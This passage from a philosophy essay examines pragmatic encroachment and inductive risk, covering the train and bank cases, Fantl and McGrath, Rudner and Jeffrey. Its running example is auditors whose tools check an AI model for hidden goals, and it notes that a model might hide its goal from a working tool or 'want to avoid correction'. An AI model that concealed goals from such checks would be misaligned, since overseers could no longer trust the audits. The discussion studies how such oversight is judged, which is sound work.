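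Contextualists explain the reluctance by saying that the standard for "knows" depends on the conversation, a little like the height required for "tall" depends on whether the subject is toddlers or basketball players. The student who says "I know the model is sound" and the executive who says "I don't know that" could both be speaking truly, because each has a different standard in mind. Sarah Moss offers a related account of belief in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019). Roughly, when we say that someone believes something, we are loosely saying that they are certain of it, much as people say it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past. How much looseness is acceptable depends on the context. On either account, the right description of a person can change while the evidence supports the same credence. Awkwardly, this means the student and the executive would not really be disagreeing,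 though it would probably sound to both of them as if they were.

In *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action* (2016), Kenneth Boyd distinguishes whether people know something from whether they act on it responsibly, and he thinks people confuse the two. To act responsibly, people must be able to give reasons to think they know what they are doing, and the situation determines how good those reasons must be. If it matters a great deal that someone is on time, they should make sure their watch is working. Even if the watch was right all along and they knew the time from it, not checking it would have been careless.

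Some of Kenneth Boyd's evidence comes from an experiment by Ángel Pinillos, who asked people how many times a student must proofread a paper before he knows that it has no typos. People gave higher numbers when the student would lose his scholarship over a single typo, which seems to support pragmatic encroachment. When 46 of the people who had answered this way explained their answers, however, only one used the word "know", and 25 wrote something to the effect that the student should check more because he had more to lose. Pinillos thinks this suggests that people treat how often the student must check before he knows and how often he should check as equivalent questions. Boyd thinks it more likely that they were judging the student's conduct.

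Another experiment, by Joseph Shin, is closer to the developer's situation. A nurse chooses a drug from memory in two minutes and gives it to a patient, and it is the right drug. People were more willing to say that she knew it was right if she had only ever had two minutes than if she had had four months and left the decision until the end. Her evidence is the same in both versions. It seems more natural to call the nurse who delayed irresponsible than to say that she lacked knowledge because she delayed. A company that had months to validate its tool and didn't would deserve the same criticism, even if the clean report turned out to be right.

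The reluctance may not be very robust. Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine described a driver who thinks he knows that his truck will make it across a rickety bridge, because 15 other trucks have. People were about as willing to say he knew when the drop was a thousand feet as when it was three. Kenneth Boyd counts several experiments on each side and considers the question unsettled. In a standard example, a woman with an urgent bill says she doesn't know whether her bank will open on Saturday. Roeber points out that just changing what she says about it can make readers think she does know. The blog post *Should one act only upon what one knows?* reports Jonathan Schaffer's suggestion that people are responding to how vividly a doubt has been raised rather than to the stakes.

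Purists don't need all of these explanations, and some of them conflict. Kenneth Boyd's seems the most useful for instruments, because it faults people for what they did about their source. An executive who neglects to check the model has done wrong whether or not it is sound. But Boyd admits that someone could accept the whole account and still believe in pragmatic encroachment.

### Knowing that it is safe and not acting on it

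If knowledge survives when the stakes rise, the executive may sometimes be able to say, "I know it is safe, but I must not act on that." Many people find this close to a contradiction. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who defend pragmatic encroachment, illustrate the oddity in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (2014) with a shipowner deciding whether to send out an old ship full of emigrants. The shipowner notes that the ship is seaworthy, and also that there is a serious risk that it isn't. He then asks which consideration is more important, decides that it is the risk, and keeps the ship in port. His decision is sensible, but his reasoning is absurd. Yet if the ship's seaworthiness really were one of his reasons, he ought to be able to weigh it against the others in this way.

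Reed agrees that nobody reasons this way, but explains it differently. Once people start to worry that a claim may be false, they stop using the claim as a reason and use its probability instead. People can use what they know as a reason only when it is safe to do so. The executive would drop "the model is sound" and work with the 2.7%, rather than weigh that claim against "the model may be flawed". In Schulz's terms, the executive would move from full reliance to partial reliance.

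The supposedly contradictory sentence also sounds fine in some cases. In one by Jessica Brown, which Kenneth Boyd discusses, a surgeon checks the patient's notes before removing a diseased kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking. Fantl and McGrath think that someone who says something like "it is seaworthy, but I'd better not send it out, just in case" is wavering. That may be true of an anxious shipowner, but the nurse is not wavering. A defender of pragmatic encroachment could insist that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is until she has looked, but it is hard to see why anyone who didn't already hold the theory would say so.

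A purist could instead deny that anyone knows the model is sound. A 2.7% chance of a flaw is quite high, and perhaps neither the student nor the executive should claim knowledge with that much risk of error. This works for the developer's example but is hard to accept as a general policy. If *L* were a million times *D*, the threshold would be one in a million, and very little of what people ordinarily claim to know is that safe from error. The purist would have to say either that people know very little or that they know many things they should not act on if enough depended on them. Reed chooses the second, which seems better, since almost everyone would refuse to bet their life against a dollar on their memory of Caesar's birthday.

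Sensible action does not always require knowledge either, as Schiffer's umbrella example shows. *Knowledge in Action* argues that rules for acting on knowledge conflict less with rules for acting on credences than critics have supposed, so a purist need not dismiss talk of knowledge as a mistake. But an executive who had settled on the 2.7%, *L* and *D* could decide about the release without first deciding whether anyone knew that the model was sound.

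## The view that stakes change what one is justified in believing

The executive's calculation may settle what the executive is justified in believing, as well as whether to release the model. Fantl and McGrath (2002) argue in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it would be rational for them to act as though it were true. Someone with less to lose might be justified in believing the same claim on the same evidence.

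### Two train passengers

Suppose you are at a station in Boston, waiting for a train to Providence to visit friends. To make conversation, you ask the man beside you whether this train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. He says it does, and that he was told so when he bought his ticket. You would slightly prefer an express but don't much care. Fantl and McGrath think you have good enough evidence to know that the train stops in Foxboro.

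In their second case, your career depends on reaching Foxboro. You have a ticket for a train that leaves in two hours and arrives just in time. Another train pulls in that is due to leave in 15 minutes, and you overhear a stranger give someone the same answer about it. He might have misunderstood the ticket seller, or the ticket seller might have misunderstood him, so you decide to check for yourself. Your evidence is the same as in the first case, but Fantl and McGrath think you are no longer justified in believing that the train stops in Foxboro.

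*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) retells a pair of bank cases that philosophers also use. You drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit a check and find long lines. You remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you go home and plan to come back then. The bank will be open, though it could have changed its hours without your noticing. If a late deposit means a small fine, it seems natural to say that you knew the bank would be open, but if it means disaster, it seems that you didn't know and should have checked.

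Purists have other explanations for these reactions. Richard Foley distinguishes rational belief, which is judged only by the goal of accuracy, from responsible belief, which is judged by all of a person's goals. On this account, the two passengers are equally rational in believing that the train stops in Foxboro, but the second would be less responsible. Keith Lehrer suggests that people should be cautious about giving their word for a claim when a lot depends on it, so it can be wrong to say "I know" even when it is true. Fantl and McGrath concede that purists can answer the train cases in these ways, and they rest their own argument on something else.

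This also limits what experiments on ordinary judgements can settle. Pinillos's experiments on proofreading and Feltz and Zarpentine's on the rickety bridge have conflicting results. If stakes turned out to have no effect on what people say, the train and bank cases would lose most of their force, but an argument that doesn't depend on them would be unaffected. If the effect turned out to be large, Foley could still say that people were judging how responsible the passenger was.

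### The argument and its critics

The argument has three premises:

1. A person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true.
2. Evidence that justifies a belief when little depends on it may be too weak to make acting on it rational when a lot does.
3. Two people can have the same evidence for a claim even though one of them has much more at stake.

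If all three are true, one of those two people can be justified in believing the claim while the other is not. Fantl and McGrath use "justified" to mean having evidence good enough for knowledge. Most philosophers would say that someone with a lottery ticket isn't justified, in this sense, in believing that it will lose, however long the odds.

The case for the first premise begins with knowledge. Suppose you know both that the train stops in Foxboro and that, if it does, boarding is the best thing you can do. You can then work out that boarding is best, and if you know that, it is rational to board. But in the second train case it isn't rational to board without checking. You do know that boarding is best if the train stops in Foxboro, so you don't know that the train stops there.

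Fantl and McGrath then extend this from knowledge to justified belief. Whether an action is rational for someone depends on their evidence and preferences. If two people have the same evidence and preferences, the same actions are rational for both, even if only one of them knows. So if a person who knows something may act on it, a person who is merely justified in believing it may act on it too.

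"Acting as if" a claim were true, in the sense used here, requires that the option that would be best if the claim were true is also the best one given what you actually know. The full condition is stricter and requires the whole ranking of preferences to match. If the train does stop in Foxboro, the second passenger should board at once, but given what they actually know, they should check first, so they fail the test.

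Most critics attack the first premise. Reed rejects it because he thinks people can know things that they should not act on. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues against linking knowledge to practical reasoning in the way this kind of argument requires. Comesaña (2013), in *Epistemic Pragmatism*, suggests that a passenger might know that boarding is best without being sure of it, and that checking would therefore be reasonable.

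A critic could instead reject the second premise by setting the standard for justification so high that anyone who met it could act on the belief at any stakes. Neither passenger would then be justified. Fantl and McGrath reply that hardly anybody could meet such a standard. You believe that your car is in the driveway because you remember leaving it there. If lives depended on its being there and you had time, you ought to go and look, so by this standard you aren't justified in believing it even when little depends on it. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019), Fantl and McGrath say they would happily give up pragmatic encroachment, the idea that knowledge depends on stakes, if someone could defend the view that knowledge requires a perfect epistemic position. They know of no adequate defence, so they reluctantly accept pragmatic encroachment.

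Comesaña argues that anyone who accepts the first premise will have trouble accepting the third. The third premise seems plausible on its own, since wanting to get to Foxboro has no effect on where the train stops.

Contextualists might try to avoid the argument by saying that the standard for "justified" varies with the conversation. Fantl and McGrath think contextualists would then have to say the same about "rational to prefer". That seems wrong, because people's judgement that the second passenger should check doesn't change from one conversation to another.

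The first premise does not justify wishful thinking. Fantl and McGrath discuss Robert Nozick's example of a parent who has good evidence that their son committed a crime and would be miserable believing it. Believing it would cause the same misery whether or not the son is guilty, so the misery doesn't affect the comparison, and the parent can still be justified in believing he is guilty. Similarly, an executive who would lose a bonus by believing that the model is flawed gains no justification for believing that it is sound.

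Fantl and McGrath also set aside cases in which the action affects whether the claim is true. For example, the conductor may be your sworn enemy and will skip Foxboro if and only if you board. The claim about the model therefore needs careful wording, because releasing a model doesn't affect whether it already has a dangerous flaw but may well affect whether it does any damage.

### What the stakes could affect

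Philosophers who accept some form of encroachment disagree about what the stakes affect. Stanley (2005) holds that whether people know something depends partly on how much is at stake for them. Fantl and McGrath extend this claim to justification. Somebody who accepted only the claim about knowledge could still say that the executive is justified in believing the model is sound but doesn't know that it is.

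The stakes could also affect whether a person has the belief at all. Mark Kaplan describes a view on which people believe something in a given context if and only if they are disposed to act in that context as if it were true. On that view, an executive who refuses to release the model because it might be flawed doesn't believe that it is sound, so there is no belief to justify. A less drastic view is that the stakes determine how high a person's credence in something must be before it is reasonable to believe it outright.

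Under all of these views, credence can stay the same when the stakes change. The student and the executive can both put the chance of a flaw at 2.7% and disagree only about whether that is low enough for belief.

### The clean report again

The executive would release the model if it were certain to be sound. So the executive passes the test only if releasing it is also rational given the actual chance of a flaw. By the purist's own formula, it is rational only if that chance is below *D*/(*D* + *L*). In the table, the student's two possible mistakes are equally bad.

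| Who has the clean report | Chance of a flaw | Chance must be below | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 2.7% | 50% | Yes |
| The executive, if *L* is 20 times *D* | 2.7% | 4.8% | Yes |
| The executive, if *L* is 1,000 times *D* | 2.7% | 0.1% | No |

Someone can rationally act as if a claim were true without being justified in believing it. Comesaña notes that people who don't care at all whether a claim is true can rationally act this way with no evidence for it, and they obviously don't know it.

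The purist would give the executive the same advice about the release in each row. But in the last row, the purist can say that the executive is as justified as the student in believing that the model is sound, which Fantl and McGrath would deny. Their condition covers all of a person's preferences at once, so an executive who fails it because of the release can't rely on the belief for smaller purposes either. Using the model in a harmless demonstration may still be sensible, because a 2.7% chance of a flaw is low enough for that. But the executive would have to defend the demonstration by citing the probability, and couldn't just say that the model is sound.

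The view also helps explain why unknown reliability can be tolerable at low stakes. If the chance that the tool is blind could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is between about 1.7% and 9.2%. The student passes throughout that range. When *L* is 20 times *D*, the executive passes at one end and fails at the other, so the executive can't tell whether the belief is justified.

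Fantl and McGrath consider an extreme choice in which being wrong would be infinitely bad and being right would bring only a small gain. They think only certainty would justify belief in that case. Someone even slightly unsure of having hands would not be justified in believing they had them when deciding whether to make a fist on those terms. Anyone who treats a catastrophe caused by AI as an infinite loss, and waiting as a finite one, would have to conclude that no instrument could justify believing that a model is sound. A purist who used the same values would never release a model, so the problem may be treating the loss as infinite.

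### Higher standards for opaque tools

Schmidt and Blatt apply pragmatic encroachment to computational reliabilism. They object that Durán and Formanek don't explain how strong a process's tendency to produce true beliefs must be. A reliable process should at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, but people usually expect much better. If something like pragmatic encroachment is right, they argue, the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes. Misses and false alarms may need separate limits, as may errors affecting different social groups. They also think that as the stakes rise, people must be able to give more elaborate reasons for calling the process reliable.

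On one view, the user is part of the process that forms a belief. When a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot from the KIARA research project. Emergency workers would steer it remotely through places too dangerous to enter, for example after a dirty bomb, and it would produce a map of the radiation there. The map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory other things may emit radiation too. Gamma rays can also overlay alpha or beta rays, which the map would then fail to show. A police officer who doesn't know this could assume an area is safe because the map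 shows no radiation there. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that because a mistake could put emergency workers and the public in extreme danger, the rate of true beliefs in typical contexts must be very high. The officer also has to learn when to distrust the map.

A high accuracy rate in typical contexts may not be enough. Schmidt and Blatt imagine an officer using the robot to investigate a possible bomb laboratory, the kind of place where the map might miss something. The map could be right in nearly every room and still be unable to detect what is in the room that matters most.

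They also don't specify how much the required rate should rise. Fantl and McGrath make a similar complaint about David Owens, who argues that people's needs and interests help determine how much evidence they need but gives no rule for how much. Fantl and McGrath's own condition gives a rule, which in the developer's case is the threshold formula. The formula is only as good as the estimates of *L* and *D*, but it is more useful than general advice to require a high rate.

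Raising the required rate for an unvalidated instrument achieves little by itself, because nobody can tell whether the tool meets the new standard. Demanding better reasons is more useful, because the auditors can at least list the reasons they have and see how weak they are. Schmidt and Blatt expect most users to depend on independent certifiers for such reasons. Developers would have to give the certifiers a description of the system's main parts, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. A purist could accept all of this as advice about using tools responsibly, much as Kenneth Boyd would.

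Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that when the stakes are high, a good record isn't enough for a user to gain knowledge from an opaque tool. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but it could be malfunctioning and the doctor can't check its output. If the doctor forms a true belief this way, they argue, it is true by luck and so isn't knowledge. They support this with a version of the safety condition, which says that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. From the doctor's perspective, the prediction could easily be false.

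It is hard to say how much of this is due to the stakes. If the system could easily malfunction without anyone noticing, a belief based on it would seem unsafe even if little depended on the prediction. The stakes may help determine how remote a malfunction must be before the doctor can ignore it. The doctor is still better placed than the executive, who has a clean report but no good evidence that the tool can detect hidden goals, so if the doctor doesn't know, the executive surely doesn't either.

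### Justification that comes and goes

If stakes affect justification, people can lose and regain justification for a belief without learning anything new about whether it is true. A passenger with an interview in Foxboro might not know that the train stops there, but would know it after hearing that the interview was cancelled. An executive might be justified in believing that the model is sound while planning an internal trial, lose that justification when someone proposes a worldwide release, and recover it when the board drops the proposal.

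Fantl and McGrath admit that this is counterintuitive but reply that purists have a similar problem. Suppose you know that a politician you support is honest. Hackers then publish emails that seem to show her taking money from her foundation, and you no longer know it. When the emails turn out to be forgeries, you know it again. That also feels too quick, but it is correct, so perhaps we shouldn't trust the feeling in the train case either.

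The comparison is only partly convincing. The emails and the discovery that someone had forged them were both evidence about the politician, whereas the cancelled interview is not evidence about the train. The reply shows that regaining knowledge quickly can feel odd when nothing is wrong, but many people would find the passenger's recovery odd because the passenger has learned nothing relevant.

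Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, make the problem worse with cases in which the safe option becomes less attractive. Jones badly needs to deposit a check and isn't sure enough that the bank will open on Saturday, so he ought to wait in line on Friday. Then he learns that his son's birthday party is that same Friday. Missing it would be bad enough that he should now go home and take his chances on Saturday. He should do the same if the bank is certain to be open, so he passes the test for knowledge. He seems to have come to know the bank's opening hours by learning the date of a party. In another case, a passenger becomes able to know where a train goes when an attendant announces that answering a question will cost $500.

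The developer's example has the same feature. When *L* is 20 times *D*, a decisive check on whether the tool can detect flaws is worth about a quarter of *D*. If the check costs more than that, the executive should release the model without it and so passes the test. If the auditors find a much cheaper way to run the same check, the executive should run it before release. Running it would be pointless if the model were certainly sound, so the executive now fails the test and is no longer justified in believing that the model is sound. A company could then protect its justification for that belief by keeping validation expensive, which can't be right.

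Fantl and McGrath answer such cases with a revised condition, which they now prefer: people know something only if it is well enough supported to be one of their reasons for acting. Jones would not say, "My son's party is on Friday, so I can assume that the bank is open on Saturday." He goes home because the gamble has become worthwhile, and he doesn't know that the bank is open on Saturday either before or after he hears about the party. Likewise, an executive who skips an expensive check is gambling on the model and doesn't know that it is sound.

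This seems right about Jones, though the new condition is less exact. One could calculate from *L*, *D* and the chance of a flaw whether the executive met the old condition, but nobody has a comparable formula for when a claim is well enough supported to be a reason. The new condition also doesn't resolve the case of the cancelled interview, as Fantl and McGrath accept.

They also deny that knowing always gets harder as the stakes rise. They claim only that a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge in some pairs of cases. Weatherson (2024) thinks that what matters is long odds, and that high stakes as such don't take knowledge away. You may know what you had for breakfast and still refuse to bet on it at a billion to one. This fits the threshold formula, which depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*.

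### Clean needles and a bet on snow

The original condition also conflicts with the principle that if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you should know the second thing. Anderson and Hawthorne describe cases of this conflict in *Pragmatic Encroachment and Closure*.

In one example, you urgently need a clean needle and have two available, each with a 98% chance of being clean. You can take one at random for free or pay a dollar for needle A, and you would rather not pay. If you were certain that both needles were clean, you still wouldn't pay, so you pass the test for "both needles are clean". But if you were certain only that needle A was clean, you would pay the dollar to avoid the other one, so you fail the test for "needle A is clean". You could apparently be justified in believing that both needles are clean but not in believing that needle A is.

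Anderson and Hawthorne argue that an obvious repair, requiring people to pass the test for everything a claim entails, would rule out far too much. Suppose you put the chance of snow in New York tomorrow at 90%, and somebody offers you a bet that would be worth taking if the chance were slightly higher. You are also 94% sure that your mother will go to Tesco this week, which has nothing to do with the weather. That claim entails that either she will go to Tesco or it will snow. Supposing this either-or claim is true raises the chance of snow to about 90.5%, which could be enough to make the bet worth taking. If it is, you fail the test for the either-or claim, and therefore for the claim about your mother. It is absurd that being offered a bet on the weather should stop you from knowing that your mother will go to Tesco.

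These cases damage the exact version of the condition more than the looser idea that people should be able to rely on what they know, which is where Fantl and McGrath now begin. But a developer who wanted a rule for when a clean report justifies belief would need the exact version, or a better one that nobody has yet supplied.

### Whether the evidence changes too

According to the moderate version of pragmatic encroachment, a worried passenger needs more evidence than a relaxed one to be justified in the same belief. The worried passenger has less evidence, according to the extreme version. Fantl and McGrath defend only the moderate version, but Comesaña argues that it commits them to the extreme one.

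The argument uses a principle about second-order evidence, which is evidence about what evidence or knowledge somebody has. If you find out that scientists have evidence of life outside the solar system, you have some evidence that there is such life. Similarly, if two people otherwise have the same evidence for a claim, but one has more evidence that they know it is true, that person has more evidence for the claim itself.

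The worried passenger can tell that it would be irrational to board without checking. If knowing something requires that it be rational to act on it, this is evidence that the worried passenger doesn't know where the train stops. The relaxed passenger has no such evidence. By the principle, the worried passenger has less evidence about the train than the relaxed one, and the third premise of the original argument is false.

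To show how strange the result is, Comesaña imagines that the station chief flips a fair coin to decide whether the train stops in Foxboro, and that both passengers know this. On the extreme view, one passenger would have more evidence for one side of the coin than for the other merely because that passenger cares so much about the train. Comesaña thinks that if this is intolerable, we should give up the principle linking knowledge to action.

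Some philosophers think that evidence can depend on practical interests. Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, a chapter of the same book, describes Parveen, who notices her friend Rahul across a restaurant. Ordinarily, her evidence would include the fact that Rahul is there. But suppose she is playing a game in which she wins money by picking a true sentence, and her choices are "Two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in this restaurant". The first is safer and costs her nothing. Weatherson argues from this example that a person's evidence can change with the choice they face. The prize can be very small, so the example again depends on odds and not on high stakes.

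The extreme view would lead the executive to count the stakes twice, because the stakes would raise the 2.7% as well as lower the threshold.

Comesaña concedes that people who realise they fall short of knowledge only because of something other than their evidence shouldn't end up with weaker evidence overall. Comesaña thinks ordinary passengers don't realise this, since it takes a controversial philosophical theory to see it. But the concession may help an executive who has written down *L*, *D* and the 2.7%, and who can therefore say, "I don't know that the model is sound, but only because a mistake would cost so much." A colleague who hears only "I don't know that the model is sound" could easily take it as new information about the model.

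## The view that stakes enter when a result is accepted and passed on

On a third view, stakes matter when an auditor accepts a result and passes it on. The auditor's credence depends only on the evidence, but to treat the question as settled and tell other people that it is, the auditor has to judge how bad a mistake would be. When an auditor writes "no hidden goal" in a safety document, colleagues who never saw the tool's output may rely on that finding, sometimes for decisions the auditor didn't have in mind.

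### How strong is strong enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgements. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose what to study and have biases like anyone else, but defenders of value-free science could answer that scientists choose a topic before the research begins and that a perfect scientist would keep personal biases out of it.

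Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies one. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Statistical tests involve the same choice. A scientist who tests at the 5% level takes a one-in-twenty risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and no theory shows that 5% is the right risk to take.

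Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that level of certainty was enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. It is about acceptance, so unlike pragmatic encroachment, it doesn't imply that higher stakes can take away someone's justification for a belief. An auditor who puts the chance of a flaw at 2.7% might accept the model as sound for use in a student's project but not for a release, without changing that estimate.

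The argument also does not let people accept whatever they would like to be true, so how much the company would like its model to be sound does not count. According to *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021), the only values the argument brings in are the benefit of believing a claim if it is true, the harm of believing it if it is false, and the corresponding harm and benefit of not believing it.

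### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) concluded instead that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all.

Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. The scientist can't tell which use to plan for from the hypothesis that the vaccine is free from active virus, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both. If the scientist applied the stricter standard, the vet would have to do without a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the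 consequences of their own decisions. The developer's auditors could likewise give the student and the executive the same 2.7%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 2.7%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 2.7%, and that this acceptance also needs a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's objection was a serious difficulty and that such difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but he didn't think they could save Rudner's.

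MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives a more recent defence of value-neutral assessment, arguing that analysts can include their doubts about a probability in the probability itself. The 2.7%, for example, already includes the 20% chance that the tool is blind. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that an analyst still has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider. Whoever calculated the 2.7%, for example, decided to leave out the possibility that a model can hide its goal from a working tool, or that the auditors' software has a bug.

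Rudner is right that anyone who reports a number must at some point stop questioning it. But accepting a probability usually puts fewer readers at risk than accepting the hypothesis outright. If the evidence supports 3.5%, a report of 2.7% leads to a wrong decision only for readers who would act differently at 3.5%. A report that the model is sound could mislead everyone who needs to be surer than the evidence allows.

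Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, imagines an ideal scientist who handles probabilities perfectly. Dressel argues that inductive risk doesn't force this scientist to make the kind of value judgements that defenders of value-free science object to, but that the scientist should sometimes make them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that real advisers can't avoid such judgements, for practical reasons. If a safety form has boxes only for low, medium and high risk, for instance, the auditor must decide which box a 2.7% risk belongs in.

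### Choices made during the study

Jeffrey's scientist only reports a probability, but scientists must make many choices before they can calculate one. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive risk and values in science* that scientists should also consider the consequences of error when making these choices, and illustrates this with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals.

In one kind of study, researchers give dioxin to some rats and compare their rate of liver cancer with that of rats that received none. Pathologists classify tissue samples, some of which are borderline. Calling every borderline sample cancerous will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and regulators may then be too strict, while calling every one healthy may lead them to be too lenient. The researchers must also choose a significance level and decide whether to assume that dioxin is harmless below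 some dose. The final probability depends on all these choices, but a reader who sees only the probability can't tell how the researchers made them.

The developer's auditors face similar borderline cases when the text tool produces an ambiguous sentence. Suppose the tool describes the model as "wanting to avoid correction" while the model is editing an essay. One auditor might count this as a sign of a hidden goal, and another might think it refers to the essay. An auditor who dismisses every such sentence will get clean reports more often from the same tool.

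MacGillivray recommends that analysts try several reasonable methods, show how much the answer varies, and leave values to a separate decision analysis. One reason is that the consequences of an error depend on what people do with the result. Overestimating the risk of flooding, for example, has different consequences for a town that improves its evacuation plan than for one that moves its residents. People also use assessments for decisions that nobody foresaw, so an analyst who tried to include the right values would have to prepare a different estimate for each possible use.

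Hicks and colleagues answer that analysts still have to choose which methods to try and how many. They accept that analysts can't foresee every use, but hold them responsible for the foreseeable ones. The auditors could easily report their results with the ambiguous sentences counted both ways, as MacGillivray would advise. But with ten such either-or choices, they would have 1,024 combinations to report. They would have to leave most of them out, and the sensible ones to keep would be those that could change an important decision.

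### Instruments whose users make no judgement

Many people who use instruments don't seem to make value judgements. Magnus gives the example of a physicist who orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue. Early users built their own counters and worried about where they could rely on them, but this physicist needn't know what every part does, and so can't weigh the trade-offs in the counter's design. A person who relies on a company's secret algorithm knows even less about its errors. A hospital technician may follow standard procedures for blood tests correctly without understanding which errors those procedures make more likely.

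These look like counterexamples to the claim that everyone who accepts a result has weighed the consequences of being wrong. Magnus replies that each of these people still risks error for a chance of being right, but that someone else may have decided how much risk to accept. The designers of the Geiger counter or the people who set the laboratory's standards may have considered the trade-off carefully. Their values then remain built into the instrument after everyone has forgotten the reasons. Magnus calls this value inertia, a phrase borrowed from Per Wikman-Svahn.

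Sometimes nobody weighs the trade-off. Magnus imagines an engineer who rushes to finish a program before a deadline while the marketing department assures customers that it is unbiased. The program's errors then reflect neither the customers' values nor the engineer's.

Magnus concludes that institutions should be able to review an instrument when values change or when people use it in a new context. Magnus doesn't say that users should re-examine every instrument they buy, since science would make little progress if they did.

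Another of Magnus's examples is closer to the case of an auditor with an unvalidated tool. A philosopher helps some biologists look for a particular kind of grasshopper in a rainforest. She knows she is less reliable than they are, but not how much less. She could decide how bad it would be to miss a grasshopper, but she couldn't adjust her reports accordingly, because she doesn't know how often she misses one.

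### A cut-off chosen for one use and reused for another

Suppose a researcher builds a detector for hidden goals in AI models. It gives each model a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is above a cut-off. The researcher has tested it on many known cases, so its error rates are not in doubt. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more hidden goals.

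The researcher is writing a paper about hidden goals and wants real examples to study. There are 1,000 small experimental models to search, 100 of which have hidden goals, and checking each alarm by hand takes a day. The last row of the table is for a developer who later uses the detector on a new model that had a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden goal before the test.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
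|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 30% |
| Real examples found by the researcher | 40 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9 | 270 |
| Days spent checking alarms | 49 | 365 |
| Chance of a hidden goal after a clean report on the new model | 6.3% | 0.8% |

The high cut-off is a sensible choice for the paper. The researcher gets 40 examples in 49 days. Using the low cut-off to get the other 55 would take another 316 days, or nearly six days each. Missing them does no harm if 40 are enough. The researcher can also truthfully write that four out of five alarms were real and that the detector classified 93% of the models correctly.

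The developer then runs the detector on its new model without changing the cut-off, gets a clean report, and quotes it in the safety documents along with the 93%. If releasing a flawed model is 20 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the executive should release the model only if the chance of a flaw is below 4.8%. The clean report leaves that chance at 6.3%, which is too high. With the low cut-off, a clean report would have brought it down to 0.8%, and the executive could have released the model.

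With the high cut-off, releasing the model whenever the detector gives a clean report would do worse than holding it back without any test. Measured in multiples of the loss from holding back a sound model, the average loss would be about 1.2, compared with 0.9 for holding the model back untested. With the low cut-off, the average loss would fall to about 0.37. The headline accuracy doesn't reflect this advantage, because the detector would have classified only about 73% of the researcher's models correctly with the low cut-off.

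This case resembles Jeffrey's vaccine example, with the researcher in the vet's position and the developer in the doctor's. Jeffrey's remedy works here if somebody has measured the error rates. The researcher can then publish the scores and the error rates for several cut-offs, and the developer can choose its own cut-off. But publishing them can't undo earlier decisions, such as what the researcher counted as a hidden goal when labelling the test cases.

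Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, argues that judgements about inductive risk don't threaten objectivity, because they raise its standards and never lower them. That seems right when a scientist responds to a serious risk by collecting more evidence. But with a fixed detector, a researcher who demands more evidence before raising an alarm demands less before giving a clean report. Raising both standards would require a better detector or more evidence from another source.

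### More evidence for opaque tools

When a tool is opaque, people may not know which trade-offs it contains. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that greater inductive risk then calls for more outside evidence connecting the tool to what it is supposed to be about. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty."

Sullivan compares two deep-learning classifiers that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas, a kind of skin cancer, from healthy moles. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer, so the classifier's link to its subject is fairly strong, at least for the white skin its makers trained it on. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers presented it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan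 thinks people should demand much more evidence before accepting that claim, partly because earlier claims to read character from faces helped justify racism and eugenics.

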